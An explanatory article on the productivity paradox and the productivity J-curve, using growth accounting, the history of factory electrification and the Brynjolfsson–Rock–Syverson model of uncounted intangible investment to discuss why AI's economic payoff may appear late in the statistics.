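# Productivity J-curves and the delayed economic payoff of AI

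## Why can a useful technology be missing from the productivity statistics?

The productivity paradox arises when a technology seems to be changing how everyone works, yet growth in the economy's output per hour barely picks up. The name comes from a reaction to a sentence that Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* in July 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." (Later authors often cite the *New York Review of Books* instead, which had no issue that day, as Yoram found in *Solow's computer age quote*.) Solow was complaining that productivity growth had slowed during a technological revolution that everyone expected to speed it up, as Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) recall in *The Productivity J-Curve*.

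The slowdown was large, and it got worse after Solow wrote. US output per hour in private business outside farming grew about 3.1 percent a year from 1950 to 1972, but only 0.83 percent a year from 1988 to 1996, according to the economic historian Paul David (2000) in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. Across the US economy, productivity growth averaged 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, then dropped to 1.3 percent from 2005 to 2016, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019), which revived Solow's puzzle for AI. The puzzle persists, as *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that AI's effects on national productivity growth appear small so far.

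### What the figures measure

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. A bakery that makes 200 loaves with ten hours of work produces 20 loaves an hour. That number can rise because the bakers found a better way to work or because the owner bought a second oven. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain. A bakery raises its TFP if it changes the order of the baking and gets more loaves from the same ovens and hours.

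Nobody observes TFP directly. Statisticians calculate its growth as a remainder, using a method that Solow himself published in 1957. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook gives the formula, which in words is:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of costs × growth of capital) − (labour's share of costs × growth of labour)

In 2025, for example, US output in private business outside farming grew 2.6 percent, capital input 2.7 percent and labour input 1.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Labour input is hours worked, adjusted for workers' skills and experience. The published growth rates imply that capital makes up about 0.4 of costs and labour about 0.6. Capital therefore accounts for 0.4 × 2.7 = 1.08 percentage points of output growth, and labour for 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.66 points. Subtracting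 both from 2.6 leaves 0.86 points of total factor productivity growth. The official figure is 0.8, and the difference is due to rounding.

Labour productivity grew faster that year, by 2.2 percent, because output rose 2.6 percent while hours rose only 0.4 percent. Extra capital per hour supplied 0.9 percentage points of that gain. An investment boom can therefore raise labour productivity without any improvement in TFP, so a good quarter does not prove that a new technology is working.

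Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is calculated as a remainder, so it also picks up anything mismeasured or left out earlier in the calculation. It includes the effects of better management and economies of scale as well as errors, and the economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance". If statisticians undercount output, TFP growth comes out too low. The same happens if they count the hours people spend building something useful but leave out the thing they built.

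That last problem matters most for a general-purpose technology, which the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg define as one that firms use across the economy, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. The steam engine met all three criteria. It first pumped water out of coal mines and later drove factory machinery, ships and trains. Carollo and colleagues judge that AI appears to meet all three as well.

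A useful technology rarely pays off without complementary investment, which is spending on the other things it requires, such as new processes, skills or buildings. Online shopping, for example, needed warehouses and a delivery network. Some of this spending creates intangible capital, meaning lasting assets without physical form, such as a tested procedure for settling insurance claims that a firm develops once and uses for years.

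National accounts include a few intangible assets. US statisticians count software, research and development, and artistic originals such as films, but not most procedures, training or brands. WIPO's *World Intangible Investment Highlights* (2026), a report from the UN's intellectual property agency and Luiss Business School, estimates that about 62 percent of intangible investment in the 29 economies it covers is missing from official statistics. Organisational capital, roughly the know-how built into how a firm runs, is the largest category of intangible investment and is among those missing.

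### Rival explanations

*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviewed seven explanations economists had given for the paradox. Most fit under one of three claims that David presented together: the statistics miss the gains, enthusiasts oversold the technology, or the transition takes much longer than people expected.

The measurement argument is that errors in price indexes can hide gains in output. Statisticians usually estimate how much an industry produced by dividing its revenue by a price index. If the index overstates inflation, the estimate is too low. In finance and insurance, which use computers heavily, even defining a unit of output is hard.

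These errors are real, but a constant error cannot explain a slowdown because it lowers measured growth by the same amount in every period. David tested the argument with a generous assumption, that statisticians understated output growth by 1.1 percentage points a year after 1966 and not at all before. The figure comes from a US government commission, which concluded in 1997 that the consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by that much each year. Correcting the error would raise TFP growth for 1966–1989 from 0.04 percent a year to 1.14 percent, still below the roughly 1.4 percent of 1929–1966.

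Measurement errors could explain the slowdown in labour productivity only if they were large and growing. One possible cause of such errors was the economy's shift towards activities that are hard to measure, such as construction, trade, finance and other services. Their share of private output rose from about 50 percent in 1947–1969 to about 60 percent in 1969–1990. But that shift accounts for less than 12 percent of the slowdown.

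A better explanation is that statisticians tend to add new products to the price index late, after their steepest price falls. By David's rough estimate, new products may have risen from 9 percent of what an average US supermarket stocked in 1975 to 46 percent in 1992. Computers made it cheaper to design, track and distribute all those varieties, so they may have made their own benefits harder to measure. The size of this effect is hard to judge, because a count of new brands is a poor guide to how much each one improved on the last, and David suspected that the average improvement had shrunk.

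The same argument came back in the 2010s, with smartphones and free online services in place of supermarket brands. People spend hours a day on things that add little to measured output, but earlier generations also got plenty of uncounted benefits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite four studies, with different methods and data, that all found mismeasurement was not the main cause of the productivity slowdown after 2004.

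The milder version of the claim that people oversold computers rests on arithmetic. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, US firms' stock of computer hardware grew about 17 percent a year and their stock of software about 15 percent, but the returns on them were worth only about 0.9 and 0.7 percent of output. Multiplying each growth rate by its share of output gives a combined contribution of just 0.26 percentage points to annual growth, a calculation that David takes from the economist Daniel Sichel. Computers could therefore be everywhere without being expected to add much to growth. David accepted this explanation of why computers added little, but thought it left open why total factor productivity (TFP) growth collapsed while firms were buying them.

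One harsh explanation is that the big payoff will never come. Fusion power and flying cars are the usual examples. For computers this looks wrong, or at least too strong, given the productivity boom of 1995–2004. The economist Robert Gordon treats that boom as a one-off, however, and the return to slow growth afterwards supports his view. Frey (2026) makes a newer version of the case in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*. He expects AI to disappoint because it creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools mostly avoided. Another possibility is that the gains exist, but firms mostly win them from each other. Two of the most profitable early uses of AI were targeting advertisements and trading financial assets, where a good part of one company's profit is another's loss.

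Slow productivity growth in the past is weak evidence that a delayed payoff is coming. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues used US labour productivity growth over one ten-year period to predict growth over the next, it explained less than 1 percent of the variation, so a slow decade could be followed by either fast or slow growth.

David, like Brynjolfsson and colleagues, favours the long transition as the explanation. Part of the delay is the time it takes for the new technology to accumulate. Computers reached their long-run level of about 5 percent of business equipment only in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the integrated circuit was invented, and ten years earlier their share had been half that. On this reading, Solow wrote his line around the time computers were becoming common. The rest of the delay comes from complementary investment, because firms must work out what to change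 and then change it, as factory owners had to do with the electric motor.

The weakness of this explanation is that it can be used to explain away any lack of gains, because a late payoff and one that never comes look the same for a long time. David conceded that the gains are not guaranteed, since firms can invest heavily in approaches they later abandon. To be convincing, the theory needs evidence from inside firms that adopters are reorganising and that they do better as the reorganisation matures.

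He also thought economists were wrong to treat the three claims as alternatives, because there was evidence for each. The supermarket case shows how they can overlap, since a slow transition can make the statistics worse while it is under way.

### Three kinds of delay

"The transition takes time" can mean at least three things: few firms have adopted the technology, adopters are getting less done while they struggle with it, or adopters are building assets that the statistics leave out. People often switch between these meanings in the same argument, although the evidence for each is different.

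Slow adoption is the simplest explanation. The adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming usable and becoming widely used. If AI raised output per hour by 20 percent in firms that produce a twentieth of the economy's output, the national figure would rise by about 1 percent, which would be hard to spot if spread over several years. This could happen even if those firms were using AI well and the statistics were accurate. Online shopping also spread slowly. It made up 0.2 percent of US retail sales in 1999, at the height of the excitement, and took about two decades to approach 10 percent. Carollo and colleagues report rapid adoption of AI, but in mid-2026 most US firms were still using it lightly or not at all.

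Suppose an insurer whose 100 clerks settle 1,000 claims a week, or ten each, adopts an AI system. Ten of the clerks end up spending all their time correcting the system's mistakes and re-entering data. The firm now settles 900 claims a week with the same staff, so output per clerk falls from ten to nine. The statistics correctly show a fall in productivity, because the disruption has reduced what customers get.

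Suppose instead that the system works well enough, and the ten clerks spend the year writing and testing a new claims procedure around it. The firm again settles 900 claims a week, and measured productivity again falls to nine claims per clerk. But if the procedure is worth as much as the work the ten clerks gave up, the firm's true productivity has not fallen. Statisticians don't count the procedure as investment, although they would have counted software written by the same clerks.

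In later years the error reverses. The procedure helps the insurer settle more claims, but no asset in the accounts explains the improvement, so measured TFP growth is too high. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this dip and overshoot the productivity J-curve.

The insurer's two bad years look identical in the official figures. Telling them apart requires knowing what the ten clerks were doing and whether their work lasted, and in a real firm the same clerks would probably split their time between correcting errors and working on the new procedure. The difference matters because the new procedure may later let the insurer make up more than the claims it gave up, while the claims lost to error correction are never recovered.

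WIPO judges that in most sectors outside technology, the deeper reorganisation of work around AI is at an early stage. Partial AI, meaning AI that can do some but not all of the tasks in a job or process, could be useful early but have little visible effect on output until late. If so, AI could improve steadily while its economic effect arrives abruptly, unlike the gradual transition that the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted in 2018.

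## Did electric power really take forty years to pay off in factories?

Factory electrification is the best-known example of a useful technology with a late payoff, and David used it to argue that the gains from computers were still to come. Thomas Edison opened the first central power stations in 1881, but productivity in US manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s. David argued that electric motors delivered their full gains only after owners redesigned their factories around them. Newer studies of individual counties and factories find that places with cheap electricity gained from it much sooner, which would mean that most of the forty-year delay came from slow adoption.

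### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of 1880, one steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned line shafts, iron or steel rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Belts ran from the line shafts to shorter countershafts, and from those down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Other belts carried power upstairs through holes in the ceiling, which could also let fire spread.

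The whole system turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use. A broken shaft could stop a room or even the entire factory. A large plant had thousands of feet of shafting and belts, plus thousands of drip oilers that the machine operators had to fill every day. Just turning the shafts took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, and they began by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement ran 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor. This was sensible at the time because the owner could keep the shafts and replace only the power source.

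In the early 1890s some firms began to use group drive, in which several motors each turned a short line shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in some 40 workshops. Managers could shut down one workshop while the others kept running, and a breakdown no longer stopped the whole plant. Short shafts could also point in any direction. The Keating Wheel Company built its 1897 factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to power with belts from a central shaft.

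With unit drive, each machine got its own motor and the overhead shafts disappeared. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials needed less carrying back and forth. With no belts in the way, cranes could lift heavy parts anywhere in the building, and workers could bring portable power tools to a large workpiece instead of moving it. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without adding floor area. Expanding a factory also became easier, since nobody had to rehang the shafts.

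Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, needed much more motor capacity than group drive. The machines in a group rarely all ran at full load, so a shared motor only had to meet their average demand plus a margin. Individual motors each had to meet their machine's peak demand, so their combined capacity was often five to seven times that of a shared motor. In the 1890s most engineers advised against individual motors except on the largest machines.

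### Why cheaper energy was a minor gain

Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. Energy for driving machinery was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product, so saving a quarter of it would lower total costs by less than 1 percent.

Moving materials cost far more. In 1934, the economist Harry Jerome estimated that handling took up over 20 percent of the average factory's wage bill (cited in Damron 2025, *Gains from factory electrification*). At an engineers' meeting in 1895, one speaker said that getting heavy pieces in and out of a machine often took longer than cutting them.

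Factory managers came to the same view. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These figures are weak evidence of the typical gain because they came from firms pleased enough to report them, and nobody compared those firms with similar ones that had kept steam.

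Unit drive became common only in the 1920s, which is odd if the gains were that large, and Devine gives several reasons for the delay. Toolmakers still designed their machines for belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 percent of their range for individual motors. Alternating-current motors were cheap and needed little attention, but they ran well at only one speed, so they didn't suit many jobs until factories moved to more specialised tools.

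Electricity was also hard to buy. In 1909, factories generated their own power for 64 percent of their motor capacity. By 1919, they were buying power for 57 percent of that capacity from utilities, which had started using large steam turbines to generate electricity more cheaply. Even then, few owners wanted to scrap working equipment. One shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

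After a factory bought motors, someone still had to work out how to use them productively. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation for free. Its sales department used engineers to sell higher productivity as part of the service. The utility was supplying some of the complementary investment described earlier.

### David's case for a long delay

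David first made his argument in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) and restated it ten years later. At the end of the 1880s, electric motors accounted for less than 0.5 percent of the horsepower in US manufacturing. Electricity's share was about 5 percent in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904, and it didn't pass half until the 1920s. By Devine's figures, it had already reached 53 percent in 1919.

The productivity figures that Devine reproduces show how sudden the change was:

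| Decade | Electric share of factory power, start and end | Change in output per hour | Change in output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | under 5% to 25% | +14% | −15% |
| 1909–1919 | 25% to 53% | +12% | −18% |
| 1919–1929 | 53% to 78% | +72% | +52% |

Before 1919, factories' capital grew faster than their output. In the 1920s, factories got much more output from both their workers and their equipment, so TFP in manufacturing grew 5.1 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, compared with about 0.2 percent a year in the previous decade, according to *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth* by Edquist and Henrekson (2006). For about three decades before the surge, TFP had grown less than 1 percent a year, as David and Wright (1999) note in *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution*.

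The timing fits David's theory, but many other things changed in the 1920s. To link the surge to electricity, he compared 15 manufacturing industries and found that productivity growth tended to speed up most in those that added the most "secondary" electric motors between 1919 and 1929. The growth in these motors accounted for only about 25 percent of the differences between industries, and the sample was small.

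The measure is also rough. Nobody collected comprehensive data on how many factories used unit drive, so David used secondary motors as a stand-in, which he described as the motors that drove tools on the factory floor. Edquist and Henrekson instead define them as motors that ran on electricity the factory generated itself. By their definition, the measure excludes every machine that ran on purchased power, just as purchased power was becoming dominant.

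Growth accounting, which splits an economy's growth among its sources, gives a more direct estimate. Damron reports that David's 1990 paper and a 2019 study by Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer attribute between a quarter and a half of manufacturing TFP growth in 1919–1929 to electrification. That is roughly 1.3 to 2.6 of the 5.1 percentage points a year, which leaves about half or more of the growth to other causes.

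Evidence from Sweden is less favourable to the theory. Labour productivity growth in Swedish manufacturing also sped up in the 1920s, but the industries where it grew fastest were not the ones that added the most motor capacity, and Edquist and Henrekson found no clear correlation between the two. This doesn't refute David, because horsepower is a poor measure of how well a factory has reorganised, but his main statistical result may not hold elsewhere.

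### Did the early adopters have to wait?

A delayed payoff in national and industry averages could mean either that factories waited decades for results after installing electricity, or that they gained quickly while most of their competitors went without it.

In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) used geography to separate the two. Early utilities could not send electricity far at a reasonable cost, so manufacturers near a hydroelectric plant got cheaper power. This mattered most in industries that used a lot of power, such as flour milling. Using census data from 1890 to 1940 on 142 industries in 134 areas, mostly large cities, the researchers measured how much faster productivity grew in these industries than in those that used little power, and tested whether the gap was wider within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant.

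This method rules out many rival explanations. If a county's river also made transport cheap, that would help light and power-intensive industries alike, so it would not widen the gap between them. If flour milling was improving everywhere, it would improve in counties without hydropower too.

By 1900, the gap in output per worker between industries that used a lot of power and those that used little was already wider near hydropower. An industry at the 75th percentile of power use had gained an extra 4 percent in output per worker there, relative to one at the 25th percentile. This extra gain reached about 11 percent by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. There was no such difference in 1880, before factories had electricity.

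Work changed quickly in these places as well. Capital per worker rose, the share of skilled craftsmen fell, and the share of less skilled production workers increased. From 1910, the affected industries also employed people in a wider range of occupations. These changes look like reorganisation, and they came much earlier than David's account suggests.

Fiszbein and colleagues repeated the comparison across the whole sample without using location, comparing only industries that used a lot of power with those that used little. The early gains disappeared, and no benefit appeared until 1930. The length of the delay in the same data therefore depends on whether the comparison accounts for who could get cheap electricity. They conclude that the main barrier was expensive or unavailable electric power, and that reorganising production was easier than historians had thought.

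One of their examples is a cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, which went electric in 1894 because the riverbank was too steep to use water power directly. General Electric had to design alternating-current motors for the mill that were reportedly at least six times as powerful as any the company had built before. The mill ran successfully on them, so a determined customer could overcome the lack of suitable equipment.

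The result for 1900 is the least secure part of the study. It relies on a 1912 map of hydroelectric plants, some of which may not have existed in 1900. When the researchers used a 1900 list of plants instead, the results were much noisier and the gains appeared only by 1920. But according to Devine, 85 percent of the generating capacity that manufacturers owned in 1899 was hydroelectric, so it makes sense that the first gains would be near water.

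The effect is also surprisingly large for an input that made up a few percent of costs. By 1920, being near hydropower had widened the gap in electricity use between the two kinds of industry by about 10 percent, and the productivity gap by about as much. Reorganisation could have multiplied the effect, but hydropower might also have attracted the better firms in power-hungry industries. The study could not follow individual factories to check this, and it had local figures on electricity use for each industry only for 1920.

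Damron did have data on individual factories, from reports that North Carolina's labour department published between 1905 and 1926. They cover 714 cotton mills, of which 5 percent used electricity in 1905 and 83 percent did by 1926. The study compares each mill's productivity before and after it electrified, so permanent differences between mills, such as location, do not affect the result. It uses mills that did not switch at the time to account for changes affecting the whole industry.

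Electrification raised a mill's output per worker by about 10 percent and its TFP by about 9 percent. The mills also installed more spindles and horsepower per worker, but TFP already accounts for those, so the closeness of the two numbers suggests that most of the improvement came from using the equipment better. Damron tested other explanations and found no sign that electrified mills ran more night shifts or made better cloth. That leaves a better factory layout as the most likely source of the gain, although the state's reports did not record how mills arranged their machines.

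Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills with no electricity. Mills that combined it with steam or water power produced only about 1 percent more, too little to distinguish from no difference. We would expect this pattern if keeping the old power system prevented mills from changing their layout. But the comparison is between different mills, and better-run mills may have been more likely to convert completely.

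Damron also tracked 1,140 factories in other industries from 1915 to 1920, where electrification was associated with about 25 percent more output per worker. The main weakness in both samples is that owners chose when to switch. A mill's earlier productivity did not predict when it would electrify, which eases this concern. But an owner might still have bought motors and hired a better manager in the same year, and the estimated effect of electricity would then include the manager's contribution.

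Neither study can rule out a difficult first year or two. Fiszbein and colleagues observed each industry once a decade, and Damron's main estimate averages all the years after a mill switched, so both could have missed a short disruption inside adopting factories. But the studies do make it unlikely that factories typically installed electricity and then waited decades for any benefit.

### What took so long?

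If adopters gained about 10 percent, why did other factories hold back? Damron looked at which factories electrified and found three likely obstacles: existing equipment, distance from a power source and lack of money.

Mills that already ran on water power were slower to switch than those that burned coal, because their power cost almost nothing once they had built the wheel. New mills had no old equipment to replace, and of the 136 that opened after 1919, only 19 did not use electricity. Three of those 19 had moved into existing factories, and another five were in towns where no other mill had electricity.

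Distance from a hydroelectric plant mattered more than it did in the county data. Factories within 30 kilometres of one were more likely to be electrified, but those between 30 and 70 kilometres away were no more likely than those farther out. North Carolina's transmission lines did not reach large parts of the state, so a factory there would have had to build its own generating plant.

The evidence on finance is weaker. In 1915, factories owned by corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than those with a single owner. The gap falls to 9 points when comparing factories in the same industry, and to 3 points after also allowing for how much capital they had. Corporations may have found it easier to raise money, or they may have owned the large factories that benefited most from electricity.

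Prices support the view that many owners were right to wait. By David's figures, the real price of electric power fell only 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, then 6.8 percent a year over the following decade and 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. An owner who kept the steam engine in 1900 might have been making a good decision given what electricity cost at the time.

The two accounts mostly agree that electricity spread slowly and that factories with cheap power benefited fairly soon. David gave slow diffusion as one cause of the delay. The accounts differ on what slowed the process. Fiszbein and colleagues stress the supply of cheap power, while David stresses the difficulty of changing everything around it.

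The surge of the 1920s cannot be explained just by factories switching to electricity slowly and gaining quickly once they did, though. Electricity's share of factory power rose by about 28 percentage points in the 1910s and 25 points in the 1920s. If every factory had received the same one-off boost when it switched, productivity should have grown at similar rates in both decades. But total factor productivity barely grew in the 1910s, then grew 5.1 percent a year in the 1920s.

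The gains are also too small. If factories with 25 percent of the industry's output had each raised their TFP by 9 percent, as in Damron's cotton mills, total TFP would have risen by a little over 2 percent over the decade, or about 0.2 percent a year. A gain of 25 percent, as in other industries, would have raised it by about 0.6 percent a year, which is still less than half of the lowest growth-accounting estimate of electricity's contribution. The shortfall is too large to be explained entirely by the use of horsepower as a rough guide to output.

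The missing growth may have come from factories that already had electricity. A plant that moved from group drive to unit drive in the 1920s, or replaced an old building with one designed for the new layout, would not count as a new adopter, so its gains would barely show up in a comparison between factories with and without electricity. This would fit David's and Devine's accounts, in which installing motors brought a modest early gain and redesigning the factory brought a larger one later. Or electricity may have mattered less than the growth accountants think, and something else drove the surge. The first explanation seems more likely, because unit drive spread at the right time and the gains managers described came from layout, but nobody has the factory records to prove it.

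Steam took even longer to affect productivity, although it required less reorganisation. Thomas Newcomen built his engine in 1712 and James Watt devised a much more efficient one in 1765, but Edquist and Henrekson find no acceleration in British productivity growth until after 1850. Estimates they cite from the economic historian Nicholas Crafts suggest that steam added only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth between 1760 and 1830, and 0.3 to 0.4 points after 1850. Devine points out that factories that switched from water to steam kept their shafts and belts. Factories were slow to switch mainly because water power remained cheaper for a long time and many owners had already paid for it. A long delay therefore does not prove that a technology was hard to reorganise around.

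The length of the delay also depends heavily on the starting date. For steam, the delay is about 140 years from Newcomen's engine and 85 from Watt's, but only 20 to 40 from the high-pressure engines that made steam practical for railways, ships and large factories. Edquist and Henrekson's estimate of 40 to 50 years for both electricity and computers also depends on the starting date, which is a reason not to apply it directly to AI. Before 1885, most electric motors produced less than one horsepower. David dates the main components of a universal electricity supply, including long-distance distribution to factories, to around 1902 or 1903. The productivity surge began less than twenty years after that.

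## How does the productivity J-curve model work?

When a mill owner paid people to plan a new layout around electric motors, the accounts recorded their wages as a running cost and did not count the layout as an asset, though it would last for years. The productivity J-curve model describes how omitting such assets affects measured TFP growth, first while firms are building them and then once they are in use.

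At the suggestion of the economist Larry Summers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the curve to one from international trade. When a country's currency loses value, its trade balance often gets worse before it gets better, because imports immediately cost more and buyers take time to switch to domestic goods. The productivity version plots the error in the statistics, measured productivity minus true productivity, which dips and then rises.

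### Two omissions that pull in opposite directions

The accounts leave out the insurer's new claims procedure twice, first as something its clerks produced and later as something they used. Syverson explains in *Understanding AI and Productivity* that missing output makes productivity look too low, while missing input makes it look too high. The two errors don't cancel out at first because firms have to build such assets before they can use them, so the accounts initially miss a lot of output and very little input. Later, the missing input grows to match the missing output.

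### From growth accounting to the formula

In the ordinary calculation, Y is measured output, K is capital and L is labour. A g stands for a yearly growth rate, so g_K is how fast capital is growing. If s is the share of income that goes to workers, statisticians often treat the rest, 1 − s, as capital's share. Measured TFP growth is then:

g_TFP = g_Y − (1 − s) × g_K − s × g_L

Now suppose a firm buys I computers in a year at a price of z each. The statistics show investment of zI. To get much use out of them, the firm also has to train people and rewrite its procedures, and the staff who do this can't serve customers at the same time.

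Let λ be the value of one computer together with the training and procedures that go with it, and let z be the computer's price. The uncounted part of that value is λ − z. If a computer costs $1,000 and the training and procedures create another $9,000 of assets, λ is $10,000 and the intangible multiplier, λ/z, is 10.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that a firm keeps investing until one more computer, once working properly, would be worth what it cost, including the output the firm gave up. They can therefore use λ as both a cost and a value.

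Across the economy, the uncounted assets that firms build in a year are worth (λ − z) × I. Call this amount u when it is written as a share of measured output:

u = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y)

The last term, zI/Y, is measured investment as a share of output. Adding the missing assets to the accounts changes the calculation in two places.

The first change adds uncounted investment to output. If the multiplier stays fixed, this investment grows at the same rate, g_I, as the computer purchases it accompanies, so including it adds u × g_I to output growth.

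The second change is that capital's share rises from 1 − s to 1 − s + u. The extra output is also extra income, and the accounts already include all wages, so the extra income must belong to capital. (This assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output.) Capital growth therefore explains u × g_K more of output growth than it seemed to.

True TFP growth is therefore higher than measured growth by u × g_I and lower by u × g_K. Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

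true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

If several kinds of capital, such as hardware and software, need hidden investment, their errors add up. The multiplier and the investment share determine how large the error can get, but its direction depends only on the last bracket. Measured growth is too low when investment is growing faster than the capital stock, and too high when investment is growing more slowly.

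### A worked example

For example, the multiplier might be 10 and investment in the new technology 2 percent of output. If that investment grows 20 percent a year and the capital stock grows 10 percent, the error is (10 − 1) × 0.02 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.018, so measured TFP growth is 1.8 percentage points too low.

Some years later, investment has reached 3 percent of output but is growing only 5 percent a year, while the capital stock is growing 8 percent. The error is now 9 × 0.03 × (0.05 − 0.08) = −0.0081, so measured growth is 0.81 percentage points too high.

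The table adds two more stages and shows what statisticians would report if true TFP growth were 2 percent a year throughout.

| Stage | Investment share | Growth of investment | Growth of capital | Error in TFP growth | Reported TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 2% | 20% | 10% | 1.8 points too low | 0.2% |
| Turning point | 3% | 9% | 9% | none | 2.0% |
| Slowdown in investment | 3% | 5% | 8% | 0.81 points too high | 2.8% |
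| Steady state | 3% | 4% | 4% | none | 2.0% |

Reported TFP growth rises by 2.6 points between the boom and the investment slowdown, although true growth never changes.

In the example, a multiplier of 10 means that when measured investment is 2 percent of output, firms also build uncounted assets worth 18 percent of output every year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use 10 for computers and software, based on an older estimate from stock prices, so the size of the J-curve depends heavily on whether that estimate is right.

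In the steady state, investment and capital grow at the same rate. In the table's last row, hidden investment is still 27 percent of measured output, but it no longer causes an error in growth. Accounts that miss a constant proportion of output and of input can still give the right growth rate, just as a bathroom scale that always reads 10 percent low will correctly show that someone has gained 5 percent. This is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues find only a small error from research and development, which US companies have funded at a stable rate for decades.

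### A later version of the formula

This formula comes from the 2018 working paper. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the article in a journal in 2021, with the same pattern of understatement followed by overstatement. In 2022, Syverson presented the joint work with the relation in a slightly different form, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive by adding hidden investment to output from the start:

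true TFP growth = (1 − η) × measured TFP growth + η × (g_I − g_K)

Here η (eta) is uncounted investment as a share of total output, both measured and uncounted. In the boom, firms make 18 dollars of uncounted investment for every 100 dollars of measured output, so η is 18/118, or about 15 percent.

The two formulas describe the same process, but the 2018 version expresses technical progress as a percentage of measured output, and the later version as a percentage of the larger total. Multiplying true growth in the first version by 1 − η gives true growth in the second. In the boom, true growth is therefore 1.7 percent instead of 2 percent, and the understatement is 1.5 points instead of 1.8.

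The choice of base also affects mismeasurement in the steady state. In the later version, true growth ends up a constant fraction below measured growth, so a small error remains. In the table's last row, reported growth of 2 percent would correspond to true growth of about 1.6 percent. Syverson's slides accordingly state that the mismeasurement "stabilizes", whereas in the 2018 paper it disappears.

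Both versions use one growth rate for all capital, counted and uncounted. This assumption is convenient because nobody has direct data on uncounted capital. But it is unlikely to be true when a technology is new, since a stock that starts near zero grows very quickly in percentage terms. If uncounted capital grows faster than counted capital, the formula subtracts too little for missing inputs, which makes the dip look deeper than it is.

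### Levels and growth rates

The level of productivity and its growth rate each follow a J-curve, but the two curves turn at different times. For example, the 100 clerks at the insurer described earlier settle 1,000 claims a week until ten of them spend a year writing a new procedure.

Suppose the procedure never wears out and lets the firm settle ten extra claims a week in every later year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, those extra claims are worth exactly as much as the 100 claims a week the firm gave up for one year.

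| Year | Claims settled per week | Error in TFP level | Measured TFP growth | True TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | none | – | – |
| Writing the procedure | 900 | 10% too low | −10% | 0% |
| First year of use | 1,010 | 1% too high | +12% | 0% |
| Second year of use | 1,010 | 1% too high | 0% | 0% |

True TFP never changes. During the first year, the firm produces 900 claims a week plus a procedure worth another 100. After that, the ten extra claims come from an asset the firm has already built. Measured TFP falls 10 percent and then rises 12 percent, and most of the rise comes from the ten clerks returning to their old jobs.

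By the second year of use, measured growth is correct again, but the measured level stays 1 percent too high for as long as the procedure lasts. The early and late errors in the level balance out once the later ones are discounted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that this should hold on average if markets price the hidden assets correctly. The same requirement doesn't apply to errors in growth rates, which don't balance in this example.

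In a whole economy, firms start at different times and the dip can last for years. Measured productivity falls further below its true level as long as its growth is understated, and the gap is widest when the growth error reaches zero. After that, measured growth is too high while the measured level is still too low.

This second period can be long. If growth were understated by 1.8 points a year for ten years, measured productivity would end up about 18 points below its true level. At an overstatement of 0.81 points a year, closing that gap would take about 22 years. In his more recent account, Syverson says the period of understatement could have lasted well over a decade for earlier technologies.

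### What makes the dip deeper?

The multiplier has the most obvious effect. Raising it from 2 to 10 would increase the understatement in the boom from 0.2 points to 1.8, which is a wide range for a number that nobody can observe directly.

The amount of investment matters just as much. At the same growth rates, investment equal to 0.2 percent of output would produce a tenth of the error. The dip may therefore be hard to see in a technology's first years, when spending on it is growing very fast but is still tiny. The dip deepens if spending keeps growing quickly once it is a noticeable part of the economy.

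Rushing can also make the dip worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that a firm that installs twice as much equipment in a year has to give up more than twice as much output. In the model, this is why companies can't copy a competitor's systems quickly and cheaply. If many firms hurry to adopt a technology at once, investment grows faster and each dollar invested probably needs more hidden spending.

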